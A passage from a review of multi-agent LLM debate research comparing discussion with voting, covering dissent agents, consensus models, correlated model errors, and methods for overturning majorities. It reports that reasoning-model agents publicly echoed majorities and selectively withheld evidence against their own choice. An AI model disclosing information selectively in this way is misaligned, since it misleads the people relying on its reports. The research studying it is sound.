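Wang and colleagues measured how often a team reached its answer without meaningful discussion, which they call silent agreement. On hard questions from MedQA, a set of medical examination questions, this happened 64% of the time in an earlier system called MedAgents, 61% in another called MDAgents, and 17% with the catfish agent. Silent agreement was slightly less common among MedAgents' wrong answers (61.9%) than among all its answers, and somewhat more common among MDAgents' wrong answers (68.1%). Wang and colleagues conclude that it is a dominant type of failure because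 it accounts for most of the older systems' errors, but it also accounts for most of their answers overall.

Across nine sets of medical questions, the catfish system's accuracy averaged 12.73 percentage points higher than that of DeepSeek-R1, the best earlier model in the comparison. But these were questions that models usually get wrong. OpenAI's o3-mini, the model on which the system runs, averages only about 28% on them alone. At that accuracy, by the break-even formula for critics, an intervention can turn right answers wrong at more than twice the rate at which it corrects wrong ones and still raise overall accuracy. On easy questions, where a quick consensus is usually correct, an agent that pushes hardest against firm agreement would put far more right answers at risk.

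#### Lowering the temperature of the argument

In Chang and Chang's system, MACI, two agents start combative and become more cooperative. A number in the prompt sets their contentiousness. At 0.9 the agents have to challenge each other aggressively, and at 0.5 they build on what they agree about. A moderator program lowers the number when further argument has stopped changing the agents' probabilities. It also raises the standard for evidence the agents can use, and it ends the discussion when progress stalls.

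Chang and Chang tested this on 1,500 cases in which a model had to name a disease from a list of symptoms. They then switched off one part of the system at a time.

| Version | Correct diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Full MACI | 77.8% |
| Contentiousness always high | 73.9% |
| Contentiousness always low | 71.8% |
| No minimum standard for evidence | 72.6% |
| Equal weight for both agents | 74.8% |

A debate in the style of Liang and colleagues, with constant hostility, scored 74.1%, about the same as the 73.9% from a majority vote over 20 answers. It did better than a debate with constant politeness. The evidence filter mattered more than whether the opposition faded or stayed constant, which fits Qiu and Gill's results when they made their agents cite code.

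In one of the published cases, GPT-4o initially put dengue fever at 60%, while Gemini offered only "viral infection". After three rounds, both put dengue, the correct diagnosis, at 60%. The discussion changed Gemini's answer but didn't make GPT-4o more confident in its own. Perhaps more usefully, MACI also listed the blood tests that a doctor should order next.

The results for MACI and the catfish agent come from their own developers. An independent test comparing permanent with triggered opposition, using the same models and budget, would be more informative than either set of results.

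### Weighing rival hypotheses

Instead of assigning an opponent, a system can make the deciding agent look for evidence against every answer. *AgentCDM*, by Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, does this with the analysis of competing hypotheses, a procedure borrowed from intelligence analysis. Several agents answer a question separately. A decision agent then lists the possible answers, collects the evidence, and marks each piece as consistent with, inconsistent with or irrelevant to each answer. It reviews the marks for bias and provisionally picks the answer with the least evidence against it. Finally, it challenges that choice and reports why it rejected the others.

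In the migration case, the two approvals rest partly on the new system having passed its tests. But the system could pass its tests whether or not the backup works, so the results are no evidence either way about whether the records are recoverable. The procedure would draw attention to the missing restore test without anyone having to play devil's advocate.

The procedure helped a little when used only as a prompt. Across five models and three multiple-choice tests, average accuracy was 65.9% for a single agent, about 66% for six voting rules, and 67.9% when the same model acted as decision agent and followed the procedure. But GPT-4's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, the hardest test, fell from 69.0% to 64.2%.

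Zhao and colleagues then trained a small model with 7 billion parameters as the decision agent. They first rewarded it for following the procedure and answering correctly, then gradually withdrew the detailed instructions. It averaged 77.5%. Most of that gain probably comes from the model answering the questions itself rather than weighing the other agents' answers, because its score depended little on how accurate those agents were. On MMLU-Pro it scored 61.8% when it read answers from Mistral 7B, which is right 32.5% of the time, and 65.7% when it read answers from a Qwen model that is right 49.2% of the time. It had also been trained on MMLU-Pro questions, and versions trained on the other two tests scored only 52% and 55% on MMLU-Pro.

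### When agreement is the failure

Chang and Chang also applied MACI to political bias in 619 news articles, which Democratic and Republican readers had rated from −2 to +2. Two agents with opposite partisan framings ended up, on average, 0.12 points from the centre, which Chang and Chang counted as a success. A system that called every article neutral would get a perfect score on this measure.

In *Preserving Disagreement*, Sela (2026), by contrast, argues that convergence can be a problem when the answer to a question depends on what people value. Agents may converge on a question with a correct answer because the evidence leads them there, but no evidence can settle how a city should trade tenants' security against new construction. On such a question, a panel with different values can show which values favour which policy, and why. That information is lost when all the members choose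 the same policy regardless of the values assigned to them, which Sela calls artificial consensus.

#### The AI Council

In Sela's AI Council, three agents each argue for one policy, criticise the other two, and reply to criticism. Seven evaluators then read the whole debate and rank the policies without seeing one another's work. Three prioritise security, and the others prioritise risk-taking, practicality, performance and simplicity. Sela had also planned for creativity, but a quirk in the program left it without its own evaluator.

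The panel considered two questions. The first was how child welfare services should balance keeping families together with keeping children safe. The options were an intensive family support programme, placement outside the home, and standard practice with large caseloads. The intensive programme was an obvious favourite because it offers more resources per family. The second question was how cities should respond to a housing crisis, and the options were rent control, deregulated building and public housing.

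To measure consensus, Sela took the number of first-choice votes for the most popular option, m, and placed it on a scale from an even split to unanimity:

(m − 7/3) / (7 − 7/3).

(The formula printed in the paper rounds 7/3 down to 2, but the published values were calculated without that rounding.) Possible values range from 14.3%, when the vote is 3–2–2, to 100%.

Every role used Mistral 7B in 25 runs per question. In another 35 runs, each evaluator used a different model with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

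| | One model | Seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Child welfare: concentration | 70.9% | 46.1% |
| Child welfare: votes for the leading option, average | 5.6 of 7 | 4.5 of 7 |
| Housing: concentration | 46.0% | 22.9% |
| Housing: votes for the leading option, average | 4.5 of 7 | 3.4 of 7 |

Both reductions are statistically significant. On housing, the single-model panel chose public housing in 23 of 25 runs. The mixed panel chose rent control in 15 of 35 runs, public housing in 12 and deregulation in 3, and the other 5 were ties. On child welfare, the mixed panel still chose the intensive programme in 32 of 35 runs.

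However, random voting can also produce low concentration. Seven evaluators voting at random would average 28.8%, higher than the mixed panel's 22.9% on housing. The consistency of the housing votes suggests they weren't random. The practicality evaluator chose public housing 91% of the time, and the performance and risk-taking evaluators each chose deregulation 74% of the time.

It is less certain that the assigned values produced the differences. The three security evaluators had the same assigned values but used different models, and they behaved differently. One consistently favoured established methods, and another often drifted into arguing about performance. Sela rightly reads this as further evidence that the choice of model matters, but it also means that some of the added disagreement came from differences between models, not values. Only one model served as the baseline, and a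 different model might have disagreed with itself more.

#### Checking whether the reasons fit the values

Sela therefore added a coherence check. Claude Sonnet 4 read each evaluator's reasoning and a definition of its assigned value, then scored how well the reasoning followed from the value. It did not see the evaluator's vote. The system then multiplied each evaluator's ranking points by that score. The scores were fairly stable on a second run, and GPT-5.2 ranked the evaluators similarly.

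On child welfare, the weighting lowered concentration from 46.1% to 40.8%, because the practicality and simplicity evaluators supported the majority position with poor arguments. On housing, where the two most coherent evaluators both favoured deregulation, it raised concentration from 22.9% to 26.6%, although this change wasn't significant. It also changed the winner in 19 of the 35 housing runs. Weighting by reasoning quality can therefore decide a question of values in favour of whichever side happens to have the better model. Sela recommends publishing the weighted and unweighted results together.

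Even with different models, both evaluators reasoned from their values in only about half of the expected conflicts between values (55.2% for child welfare and 44.8% for housing). These cases were considered trustworthy whether or not the evaluators disagreed.

#### Three failed designs

The coherence check replaced three designs based on the Delphi method, in which experts revise their judgements over several rounds after reading anonymous feedback. All three failed:

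- Each evaluator read summaries of all the others' criticisms. The evaluators fled to whichever option nobody had criticised, often one that nobody had originally supported.
- Each evaluator read criticism only from an evaluator with opposing values. Even one relevant counter-argument was enough to dislodge some of them, and a second round made it worse.
- Each evaluator reread its own reasoning and checked it against its values. In ten test runs, no vote changed.

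Sela concludes that models of this size either hold their position completely or give it up completely, with no middle state in which they consider an objection and reject it. That is a good reason to keep small evaluators apart. Sela acknowledges that larger models can weigh an argument more gradually, so the finding may have little bearing on a panel of frontier models.

### How often different models err together

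When a question has a correct answer, using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues also examined 349 models on 12,032 questions from a second leaderboard. When two models both missed a question, they gave the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more when both were wrong. So did more accurate models, even across different companies and architectures. Using the best model from each of three companies may therefore provide less diversity than expected.

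Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model to select a quarter of the applicants for interview. Around 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with the 0.3% expected if the choices were independent. Some of that overlap is legitimate, since an unsuitable applicant should do badly with every employer, but an applicant whom one employer's model misjudges can't rely on the other 19 employers' models to judge them correctly.

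The rate at which two models agree when both are wrong does not show how often both are wrong. Suppose two models each miss ten questions out of 100 and share only one mistake, on which they give the same answer. They agree on 100% of their joint errors, yet they are an almost ideal pair because they rarely fail together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by dividing the number of cases in which both models give the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one is wrong. In the example, that is one in 19, or about 5%.

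Confidence scores don't reliably reveal mistakes that models share. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all got six of 46 difficult science questions wrong, and the wrong answers that GPT-4.1 shared with Claude models had high confidence scores from both. The sample is small, and one comparison included only 12 shared mistakes and wasn't statistically significant. Still, the results give little support for treating agreement between two companies' models as confirmation that an answer is correct.

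### One strong model or several

*Against Homogeneous Consensus*, a position paper, argues that scientific discovery needs adversaries built on different models, and illustrates this with a simulated dispute about the causes of Alzheimer's disease. A simpler alternative is to give one strong model several personas, which also avoids letting weak models vote. A fair test would give both kinds of panel the same questions and budget. Sela didn't compare the AI Council with a frontier model playing all seven evaluators, and argues only that repeated runs of one model would vary around that model's own biases.

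The closest results are mixed on whether a panel benefits from using different models. In Wang and colleagues' system, o3-mini averaged about 45% when it played several roles and 28% when it worked alone, so a panel doesn't need different models to improve on its members. In MACI, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus together diagnosed 78.6% of cases correctly, compared with 73.4% for GPT-4o alone. But Chang and Chang don't report a result for two GPT-4o agents, so the gain may have come more from adding a second agent than from that agent's different training.

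Mixed panels look worse when one member is much stronger than the rest. Zhao and colleagues gave their trained decision agent three answers drawn from a pool of five models, including GPT-4. The agent scored 78.9% on the general-knowledge test MMLU, where GPT-4 alone scored 84.7%, and 67.9% on MMLU-Pro, against GPT-4's 69.0%. It beat GPT-4 only on school science, by 93.0% to 91.3%. GPT-4's answer wasn't in every draw, which makes the comparison a little harsh on the panel, but a company that can afford GPT-4 would include it every time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a vote of 15 models also did worse than its best member.

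For a factual question, the first step is to find out whether one available model is clearly better than the others. If one is, the others are probably more useful for raising objections that it has to answer than for outvoting it. For questions of value, no model is the most accurate, and Sela's results give a reason to use several models even if some of them argue less well.

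## When discussion improves on a vote

Discussion takes more computation than an immediate vote because every agent has to read and write again, so it is worthwhile only if it leads to a better answer. On standard test questions, the answer after discussion is usually no better than the vote.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared a majority vote on the first answers of five agents with a vote taken after discussion. These are their results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, when every agent read all the others' answers over two rounds:

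| Test | One agent | Discussion, then vote | Vote only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4% | 76.0% | 99.0% |
| School mathematics | 87.1% | 88.7% | 94.0% |
| Professional medicine | 78.7% | 80.5% | 79.4% |
| Formal logic | 49.1% | 55.6% | 54.0% |
| Sentence completion | 78.8% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Common sense | 81.5% | 85.7% | 83.0% |
| Judging helpfulness and harm | 47.7% | 49.7% | 48.7% |
| **Average** | **72.1%** | **73.8%** | **76.9%** |

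The vote scored three points higher than discussion on average while using a third as many answers. Its entire lead came from the two mathematics tests, and discussion was level or slightly ahead on the other five. With Llama 3.1 8B, the vote was ahead on five of the seven tests. With three GPT-4 agents, the two methods scored within 1.6 points of each other on all four tests that Choi and colleagues ran.

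### Why discussion can leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model in which an agent's belief works like an urn of coloured balls. Suppose the urn holds six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one. The agent answers by drawing a ball, so it has a 60% chance of being right. In each round it reads the group's latest answers, including its own, and adds one matching ball for each.

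With three identical agents, an average of 1.8 of the three answers are right, so the agent's expected chance of being right in the next round is (6 + 1.8) / (10 + 3), which is still 60%. Three right answers would raise the chance to 69% and three wrong ones would lower it to 46%, but the expected value stays the same from round to round. Mathematicians call such a process a *martingale*, and a gambler's fortune in a fair game is the usual example.

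The proof assumes that each agent reads agents whose beliefs, on average, match its own. This holds when all the agents are identical and everyone reads everyone. The urn model also makes a bigger assumption, that every answer adds one ball whatever reasons come with it. An answer backed by a sound proof therefore has no more influence than a confident guess. The theorem shows that reading other agents' answers isn't enough to improve accuracy, but it leaves open whether reading their reasons might be.

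The theorem also concerns the average agent rather than the group's vote, which discussion can make slightly worse. Agents that have read the same answers become more alike, so their errors overlap more. In the example, a vote by three agents is right 64.8% of the time without discussion and 64.6% after one round. If each agent starts with a tenth as many balls, in the same proportions, the accuracy after discussion falls to 62.6%, because each answer an agent reads then sways it more.

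Over five rounds, the average accuracy of individual agents stayed essentially flat in most of the tests by Choi and colleagues, but on formal logic the Qwen agents fell from 49.4% in round 1 to 40.5% in round 5. The published averages start at round 1, when the Qwen agents averaged 54.0% on arithmetic, although the same model scored 81.4% alone. If round 1 means the answers after the first exchange, as those numbers suggest, then that exchange lowered accuracy sharply and the published averages leave out the drop. One possible cause is the 512-token cap on each answer, which leaves less room for calculation when an agent also comments on four other solutions.

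### Tests at equal cost

The early evidence for discussion was more favourable. In 2023 Du and colleagues reported that discussion scored 81.8% on arithmetic, against 69.0% for a majority vote, and 85.0% against 81.0% on school mathematics. Each test used 100 problems, so the four-point lead on school mathematics is within the margin of error, but the arithmetic lead is too large to dismiss that way. They also found cases in which every agent was wrong at first and the group still reached the right answer, which a vote on the first answers can't do.

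Two features of that comparison favoured discussion. Du and colleagues don't report giving the vote as many answers as the discussion used. The method of extracting the final answer can matter even more. When Choi and colleagues applied Du and colleagues' extraction method to Qwen's answers on school mathematics, discussion scored 75.3% and the vote 67.0%. When they told agents to put the final answer in a fixed format, discussion scored 88.7% and the vote 94.0%. Perhaps a second round gives an agent another chance to write its answer in a form that the scoring program recognises. The 2023 result came from a different model, so this doesn't prove that it was an artefact, but it does show that the extraction method can reverse the conclusion.

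The usual control for compute is *self-consistency*, in which one model answers the same question several times independently and the most common answer is chosen. Smit and colleagues reported in 2024 that discussion didn't consistently beat self-consistency. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) reports a larger test with 23 open models. Three agents each gave three answers during a discussion, and the control was a vote on nine independent answers.

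| Test | One answer | Discussion | Vote on nine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School mathematics | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| General knowledge | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common sense | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Discussion clearly beat a single answer on three of the tests. The advantage disappeared against nine votes, and the vote was significantly better on common sense. Discussion also used 3.4 times as many tokens in total, because the agents kept rereading one another's answers.

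Discussion overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities in teams of different models, compared with 42.9% in teams of identical models. Nearly all of the improvement came from the first exchange, and accuracy stayed flat from the second round to the fifth. But using the same budget to draw more independent answers worked at least as well. Across 80 mixed teams, discussion scored 88.4% and a vote among the same models scored 89.4%.

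Ferreira and colleagues also found an error that may affect other studies. Long discussions exceeded some models' context windows without warning. Discussion scored 1.8 points below the vote before this was fixed and tied with it afterward. The researchers chose small models because the strongest ones have little room to improve on these tests, so the results provide little evidence about frontier models on harder problems.

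In *Think More or Read More?*, Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026) give each agent a fixed number of tokens for everything it reads and writes. With 4,000 tokens, a 200-token question and 400-token messages, an agent has 3,400 tokens left for its own reasoning in a group of two and 1,000 in a group of eight. Adding an agent supplies one more vote but leaves every agent fewer tokens for reasoning.

Across 980 comparisons with five open models, self-consistency matched or beat discussion 93% of the time, and discussion was significantly better in only 0.5%. The gap was largest with small token budgets and almost disappeared with large ones. Counting tokens read the same as tokens written puts discussion at a disadvantage, so the results with large budgets are probably a better guide to ordinary use. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wunderlich and colleagues in which discussion did better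 than self-consistency when each agent had its own token budget.

Discussion may also appear to help because it gives agents a second try. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) tested this by letting agents revise their answers without seeing any others. On a difficult set of general-knowledge questions, this isolated revision did at least as well as discussion for all three models. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that discussion did slightly better than voting on average, but this small difference concealed many gains and losses that cancelled out.

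### Giving the right answer an advantage

In the urn model, discussion improves accuracy if right answers carry more weight than wrong ones. Choi and colleagues tested the extreme case by freezing an agent's answer as soon as it was right. Average accuracy after five rounds rose from about 71% to 83%. This method can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the answer. It also slightly overstates the benefit of discussion, since an agent that keeps changing its answer to a multiple-choice question will sometimes land on the right option by luck.

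They then used the majority's answer as a stand-in for the right one. In one version, agents that agreed with the majority kept their answers, and in the other, each agent copied the majority 30% of the time. Both improved on ordinary discussion, but their best average was 76.3%, below the 76.9% from voting without discussion. If the majority is the best available guide to the truth, it makes more sense to vote without discussion.

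Other proposals guide agents with a signal that doesn't depend on how many of them support each answer. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that weighting answers by confidence makes the discussion drift toward the right answer if confidence correlates with correctness. That condition can fail, as when GPT-4.1 and Claude models agreed on wrong answers with high confidence. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) instead trains agents to judge the arguments they read, and proves a similar drift if their judgement favours the right answer.

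Estornell and Liu change what the agents read before each round. Their system can keep only the answers that differ most from one another, keep only those closest to the question, or try to find and refute misconceptions. They prove that the first method makes a group less likely to settle on a misconception that at least half of its members share, and they report that the changes improved results on four tests. When the majority is right, however, keeping the most different answers would also preserve unusual wrong ones, so the first method is better suited to questions on which models share a mistake than to easy questions.

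All of these methods need at least one agent to propose the right answer. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the martingale result with a theorem by Hu and colleagues, in which discussion can beat the first vote if at least one agent starts with a correct answer. *When Debate Helps* (2026) reports compatible experimental results, finding that discussion helps when a minority proposes the right answer and the system can verify it.

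### A model of withheld dissent

Agents in a minority can't persuade others of the right answer if they don't state it. *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this problem. In the model, agents choose between a right and a wrong answer. Each has a private answer and makes a public statement, and the others see only the statement.

An agent that privately agrees with most of the statements it sees gives its own answer. When the majority contradicts it, the model allows two courses:

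- With probability c, the *withholding rate*, the agent states the majority's answer. With probability a, the *internalization rate*, it then adopts that answer in private too.
- Otherwise, the agent states its own answer.

An agent that has stated an answer may reconsider it. The probability that it does so is ρ, the *reconsideration rate*, times the share of visible statements that disagree with its answer. After reconsidering, the agent is right with probability r.

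#### Where the threshold comes from

The hardest case for a group is when nearly every agent is wrong. The group recovers if the small share of agents that are privately right, whether or not they state the right answer, grows from round to round.

Every agent with the right answer faces a majority with a wrong one. The probability that the agent withholds its answer but still holds it privately is c(1 − a). The probability that it speaks up and remains right is (1 − c)(1 − ρ(1 − r)), where ρ(1 − r) is the chance that it reconsiders and gets the answer wrong.

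Meanwhile, some wrong agents see a right statement and switch. An agent that reads q statements has about a qY chance of seeing a right one. That statement makes up 1/q of what it reads, so the chance that it leads the agent to reconsider is ρ/q. The q cancels, and switching adds ρrY to the share of right agents. Together:

next Z = [c(1 − a) + (1 − c)(1 − ρ(1 − r))]Z + ρrY.

Only right agents that speak up state the right answer, so at a steady state Y = (1 − c)Z. Substituting this and writing g for ρ(2r − 1), the *net correction rate*, gives the factor

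1 − ca + (1 − c)g.

The term ca is what the minority loses when its members withhold and then adopt the majority's answer. The term (1 − c)g is what it gains by speaking up. The minority holds steady when the two are equal, which happens at the critical withholding rate

c\* = g / (g + a).

Below c\* the right minority grows, and above it the minority dies out.

If a = 0.5, ρ = 1 and r = 0.8, then g = 0.6 and c\* = 0.6 / 1.1 = 0.545. The group can therefore recover only if agents withhold less than about 55% of the time. The factor is 1.27 when c = 0.3 and 0.83 when c = 0.7.

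The factor marks the threshold exactly, but it isn't the growth per round, because agents read statements from the previous round and dissent takes a round to have its effect. Following Z and Y together gives growth of about 1.18 per round at c = 0.3 and 0.87 at c = 0.7. At 1.18, a small minority needs about four rounds to double, so a short discussion may end before the recovery is visible.

#### What the formula implies

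If a = 0, c\* is 1. Agents that conform in public but keep their own answers in private don't lock the group into an error, because some of them will eventually speak. If r is one half or less, g is zero or negative, and no amount of openness will correct the group's error. With r at exactly one half and no withholding, the factor is 1, so the correct minority neither grows nor shrinks on average, as in the martingale result, though this model has different rules.

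The threshold matters when the majority starts out wrong. If g is positive and every agent has the right answer, the group keeps it at any withholding rate, because there is no dissent to withhold. A choice between two options is also the worst case, because all the wrong agents agree with one another. With more options, their votes can split, so the right answer can lead with fewer supporters.

The derivation assumes that the group is so large that each agent sees a random sample of it, and that each agent sees at least three others. The experiments used groups of four or five, so c\* is less useful as a strict threshold for real groups than as a guide to which ones recover more often.

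### When each agent has different clues

On most standard tests, every agent has the same question and the same information, so agents can offer each other new arguments but no new facts. In a *hidden-profile task*, each member of a group has different clues, and the group can find the right answer only by combining them. Stasser and Titus introduced these tasks in 1985 for groups of people, who often fail because they concentrate on the information that everyone already has. Mansuri and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, as evidence that dissent can help groups overcome this problem. The migration panel would face such a task if the third agent were the only one that had read the maintenance log.

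In the main experiment, five copies of a model acted as a hiring panel choosing between two candidates. The evidence consisted of positive findings of equal weight, and the candidate with more findings was the right choice. A briefing that everyone read had three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. Most agents also had one private finding for the weaker candidate and two for the stronger, so they saw four findings for the weaker candidate and three for the stronger. These agents each needed two more findings for the stronger candidate from their colleagues to see that the stronger candidate was ahead. Up to three informed agents had enough private findings to choose correctly from the start.

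The panel discussed each of 120 tasks for three rounds. In each round, an agent could recommend a candidate and disclose one private finding, but it couldn't argue. The agent gave its private answer in a separate call to the model, with a promise that nobody on the panel would see the reply.

Mansuri and colleagues ran nine models under three conditions. In one, they asked the agents for honesty and told them that "a lone correct dissent is worth more to this team than agreement". In another, they added no instruction. In the third, they told the agents to avoid friction and defer to the emerging consensus unless they were certain it was wrong, and said they would be marked on cohesion as well as correctness.

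Agents stated the majority's answer more often as the pressure to conform increased. The gain from discussion over a vote on the first answers shrank as the withholding rate rose relative to c\*. The order of the results stayed the same when Mansuri and colleagues estimated the rates on half the tasks and measured the gain on the other half, so the order doesn't come from using the same data twice.

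#### What the private answers measure

The measured withholding rate can include agents that were persuaded between rounds, because it counts every round in which an agent states the majority's answer after privately giving a different one in the round before. In models that reason before answering, the private answer had usually moved to the majority's as well, and the evidence on display usually supported the majority. Those agents were mostly following incomplete evidence rather than hiding an opinion. Agents that stated one answer while privately giving another appeared mainly with GPT-4o mini and under the instruction that valued cohesion.

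In the model, an agent that faces a contrary majority states an answer that differs from its private one with probability c(1 − a). When a is high, this probability can be small even if c is large. An instruction to be honest would then have little effect, because most agents already state the answer they would give in private.

Even the private answer is not necessarily a belief. Mansuri and colleagues treat it as an operational measure and note that a model's reply may depend on context and wording. When they asked for the public and private answers in one reply, models changed their private answers less often. The estimates of a, ρ and r also changed, but the estimate of c was more stable.

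It is also unclear from the logs whether dissent causes agents to reconsider. In a check that shuffled the dissent in the transcripts, reconsideration increased in proportion to dissent in fewer than half of the settings. GPT-4o mini changed its private answers whether or not it saw dissent. The estimate of g therefore describes how often agents moved toward or away from the right answer in these discussions, whatever the reason.

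#### Results on other tasks

Mansuri and colleagues repeated the experiment on three existing sets of questions, with the clues divided among the agents:

- In HiddenBench, each private clue rules out one wrong option. Discussion produced large gains, which fell as withholding rose relative to c\*.
- In MedEInst, a set of medical diagnoses, one finding changes the correct diagnosis and only some agents have it. The gains were small but followed the same pattern.
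- In MuSiQue, the agents must connect facts from several documents. The gains were again small, and their relation to withholding was unclear.

On MuSiQue, the estimated net correction rate was negative for every setting. This makes c\* zero, so the model predicts no recovery, but some groups recovered anyway. The paper offers two reasons: agents that get a free-text question wrong give different wrong answers instead of agreeing on one, and clues stay visible after an agent discloses them.

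The task affected withholding about as much as the instruction did. Agents followed the majority least on HiddenBench, where a single clue is a strong reason to object, and most on MedEInst, where even the crucial clue looks weak compared with the shared case description. This suggests giving a potential dissenter specific evidence to support an objection, such as the maintenance log in the migration case.

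### Reasoning and the selective use of evidence

Models that reason before answering stated the majority's answer less often than the other models did, but they all still exceeded their critical rate, c\*, under every instruction. Their c\* was low because their private answers moved readily to the majority's.

Mansuri and colleagues then switched reasoning off in six models, or turned it down as far as possible for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Withholding didn't change consistently. Internalization fell or stayed the same, while the net correction rate and the gain from discussion rose in all six. On these tasks the clues largely determine how many agents start out right, so a larger gain means a better final result. This isn't a reason to turn reasoning off in general, because on ordinary questions reasoning also improves the first answers, which could easily outweigh the smaller gain from discussion.

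Part of the problem was that reasoning models tended to share findings that supported their own choice and withhold those that pointed to the stronger candidate. Panels of GPT-4o mini more often disclosed enough evidence to settle the question, but made worse use of it.

Panels almost never answered correctly without enough shared evidence, so a panel's accuracy was roughly the proportion of rounds in which it had enough, multiplied by its chance of answering correctly in those rounds. For example, a hypothetical panel that shares enough evidence in 50% of rounds and answers correctly in 80% of those is right about 40% of the time. A panel that shares enough in 80% of rounds and answers correctly in 60% of those is right about 48% of the time, even though its members reason less well. This is why GPT-4o mini gained more from discussion than the stronger models did.

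Instructing agents to disclose the finding that most threatens their own recommendation might address this more directly than appealing to their honesty, but Mansuri and colleagues didn't test such an instruction.

### Controlling what the agents state

Something else that varies between models and tasks could explain the relation between withholding and the gain. To test for a causal effect, Mansuri and colleagues fixed c for four models on the hiring tasks and HiddenBench, and recorded their predictions before running the experiment.

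To set c at 1, the program replaced each agent's public answer with the majority's. This nearly removed the gain, as predicted, but the design made that result almost unavoidable. The program scored the group on its public answers, which were copies of the previous majority's answer, so a wrong first majority could hardly change unless the group was closely split.

The more informative test set c to 0, which replaced each agent's public answer with its private one, so no agent could conform publicly while privately disagreeing. The gain from discussion rose for GPT-4o mini and barely changed for the other three models, whose public and private answers already matched. Withholding in the strict sense can therefore reduce the benefit of discussion, but three of the four models did little of it.

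Even where the model ranks the groups correctly, it underestimates how often a group recovers from a wrong first majority. The recoveries it misses occurred when private clues became part of the shared evidence. The model tracks only whether each answer is right or wrong, so it cannot represent a new fact that changes everyone's mind at once.

Since the results depend so heavily on those facts, a vote may be the wrong alternative to compare with discussion on these tasks. Asking the same question of agents that each have only some of the clues doesn't combine the clues. Giving them all to one agent does, and it would reduce the hiring panel's problem to counting. The case for discussion is stronger when the material is too long for one agent to read well, or when confidentiality rules prevent anyone from putting it all in one place.

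## When to overturn the majority

If a panel is still split after discussion, a system can follow the majority or *flip* to the minority's answer. Flipping corrects an error if the minority is right, introduces one if the majority is right, and doesn't affect accuracy if both are wrong. When all mistakes are equally serious, a system should therefore flip only if the minority is more likely to be right than the majority. That threshold changes when some mistakes are more serious than others, as it did for the migration.

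### Minority Sentinel

In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) searched discussion records for signs that the minority is right. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1,754 questions from six tests, playing a rigorous auditor, a balanced analyst and an intuitive challenger. They first answered each question separately, then discussed it for two rounds, saying in each round whether they had changed their answer and why.

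The discussions ended in 686 two-to-one splits, and the minority was right in 175 of them, about one in four. Majority voting scored 74.3% over all the questions. Choosing the right side in every split would have scored 84.3%, and always choosing the minority would have scored 19.2 points below majority voting.

He and colleagues count the majority as right in the other 511 splits. If so, the vote was right on about 74% of the 1,068 questions that didn't end in a two-to-one split, and on 74.5% of those that did. If the models' errors were independent, a unanimous vote should be much more reliable than a split one. Either the three companies' models shared many errors, or both sides were wrong in some of the 511 splits. The second explanation can't apply to the WinoGrande test, because each question has only two options, yet the vote was no more accurate there without a split (84%) than with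 one (86%).

For each split, the system records 22 features of the discussion:

- Ten describe how the agents argued, such as whether the minority kept its position throughout and how many endorsements each side's reasoning received.
- Four describe the votes, such as how many agents changed their answer. Two of these can't help, because every two-to-one split has a margin of one vote and two final answers.
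- Eight come from GPT-4o, which reads both sides' reasoning without the correct answer. It scores the quality of each, looks for logical gaps and counts agents that switched without a real reason.

LightGBM uses these features to estimate the probability that the minority is right. It builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The system switches to the minority's answer when the estimate exceeds a threshold. For each test, He et al. chose the threshold that maximised the gain while keeping at least 95% of the majority's right answers.

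| Test | Splits | Minority right | Threshold | Correct flips | Wrong flips | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 33 | 14 | 0.85 | 5 | 0 | 5.21 |
| CommonsenseQA | 115 | 54 | 0.88 | 3 | 2 | 0.40 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76 | 16 | 0.60 | 11 | 0 | 8.03 |
| MMLU-STEM (science and mathematics) | 236 | 49 | 0.76 | 16 | 7 | 1.24 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76 | 21 | 0.87 | 3 | 0 | 1.43 |
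| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 150 | 21 | 0.94 | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| **All** | **686** | **175** | | **39** | **9** | **1.71** |

The system overturned the majority correctly 39 times and wrongly 9 times, for a net gain of 30 questions out of 1,754, or 1.71 percentage points. It recovered the correct answer in 22% of the cases where the minority was right.

GPT-4o did worse as a judge. It read the same discussions and ruled on each one, making 70 correct flips and 94 wrong ones, a loss of 1.37 points. He and colleagues blame blind spots that the judge shares with the agents. But 43% of its flips were correct, against 25.5% for random flips, so it could tell to some degree when the minority was right. It also had no threshold for flipping, while Minority Sentinel had one tuned for each test. A judge that reported its confidence and flipped only when it was very sure might have produced a gain.

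Letting a panel of judges discuss a case doesn't reliably improve on a majority vote. In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), switching from a majority vote to discussion raised one model's accuracy from 77.8% to 81.8% on one test but lowered another model's from 81.8% to 74.0% on a different test.

#### How the thresholds inflate the gain

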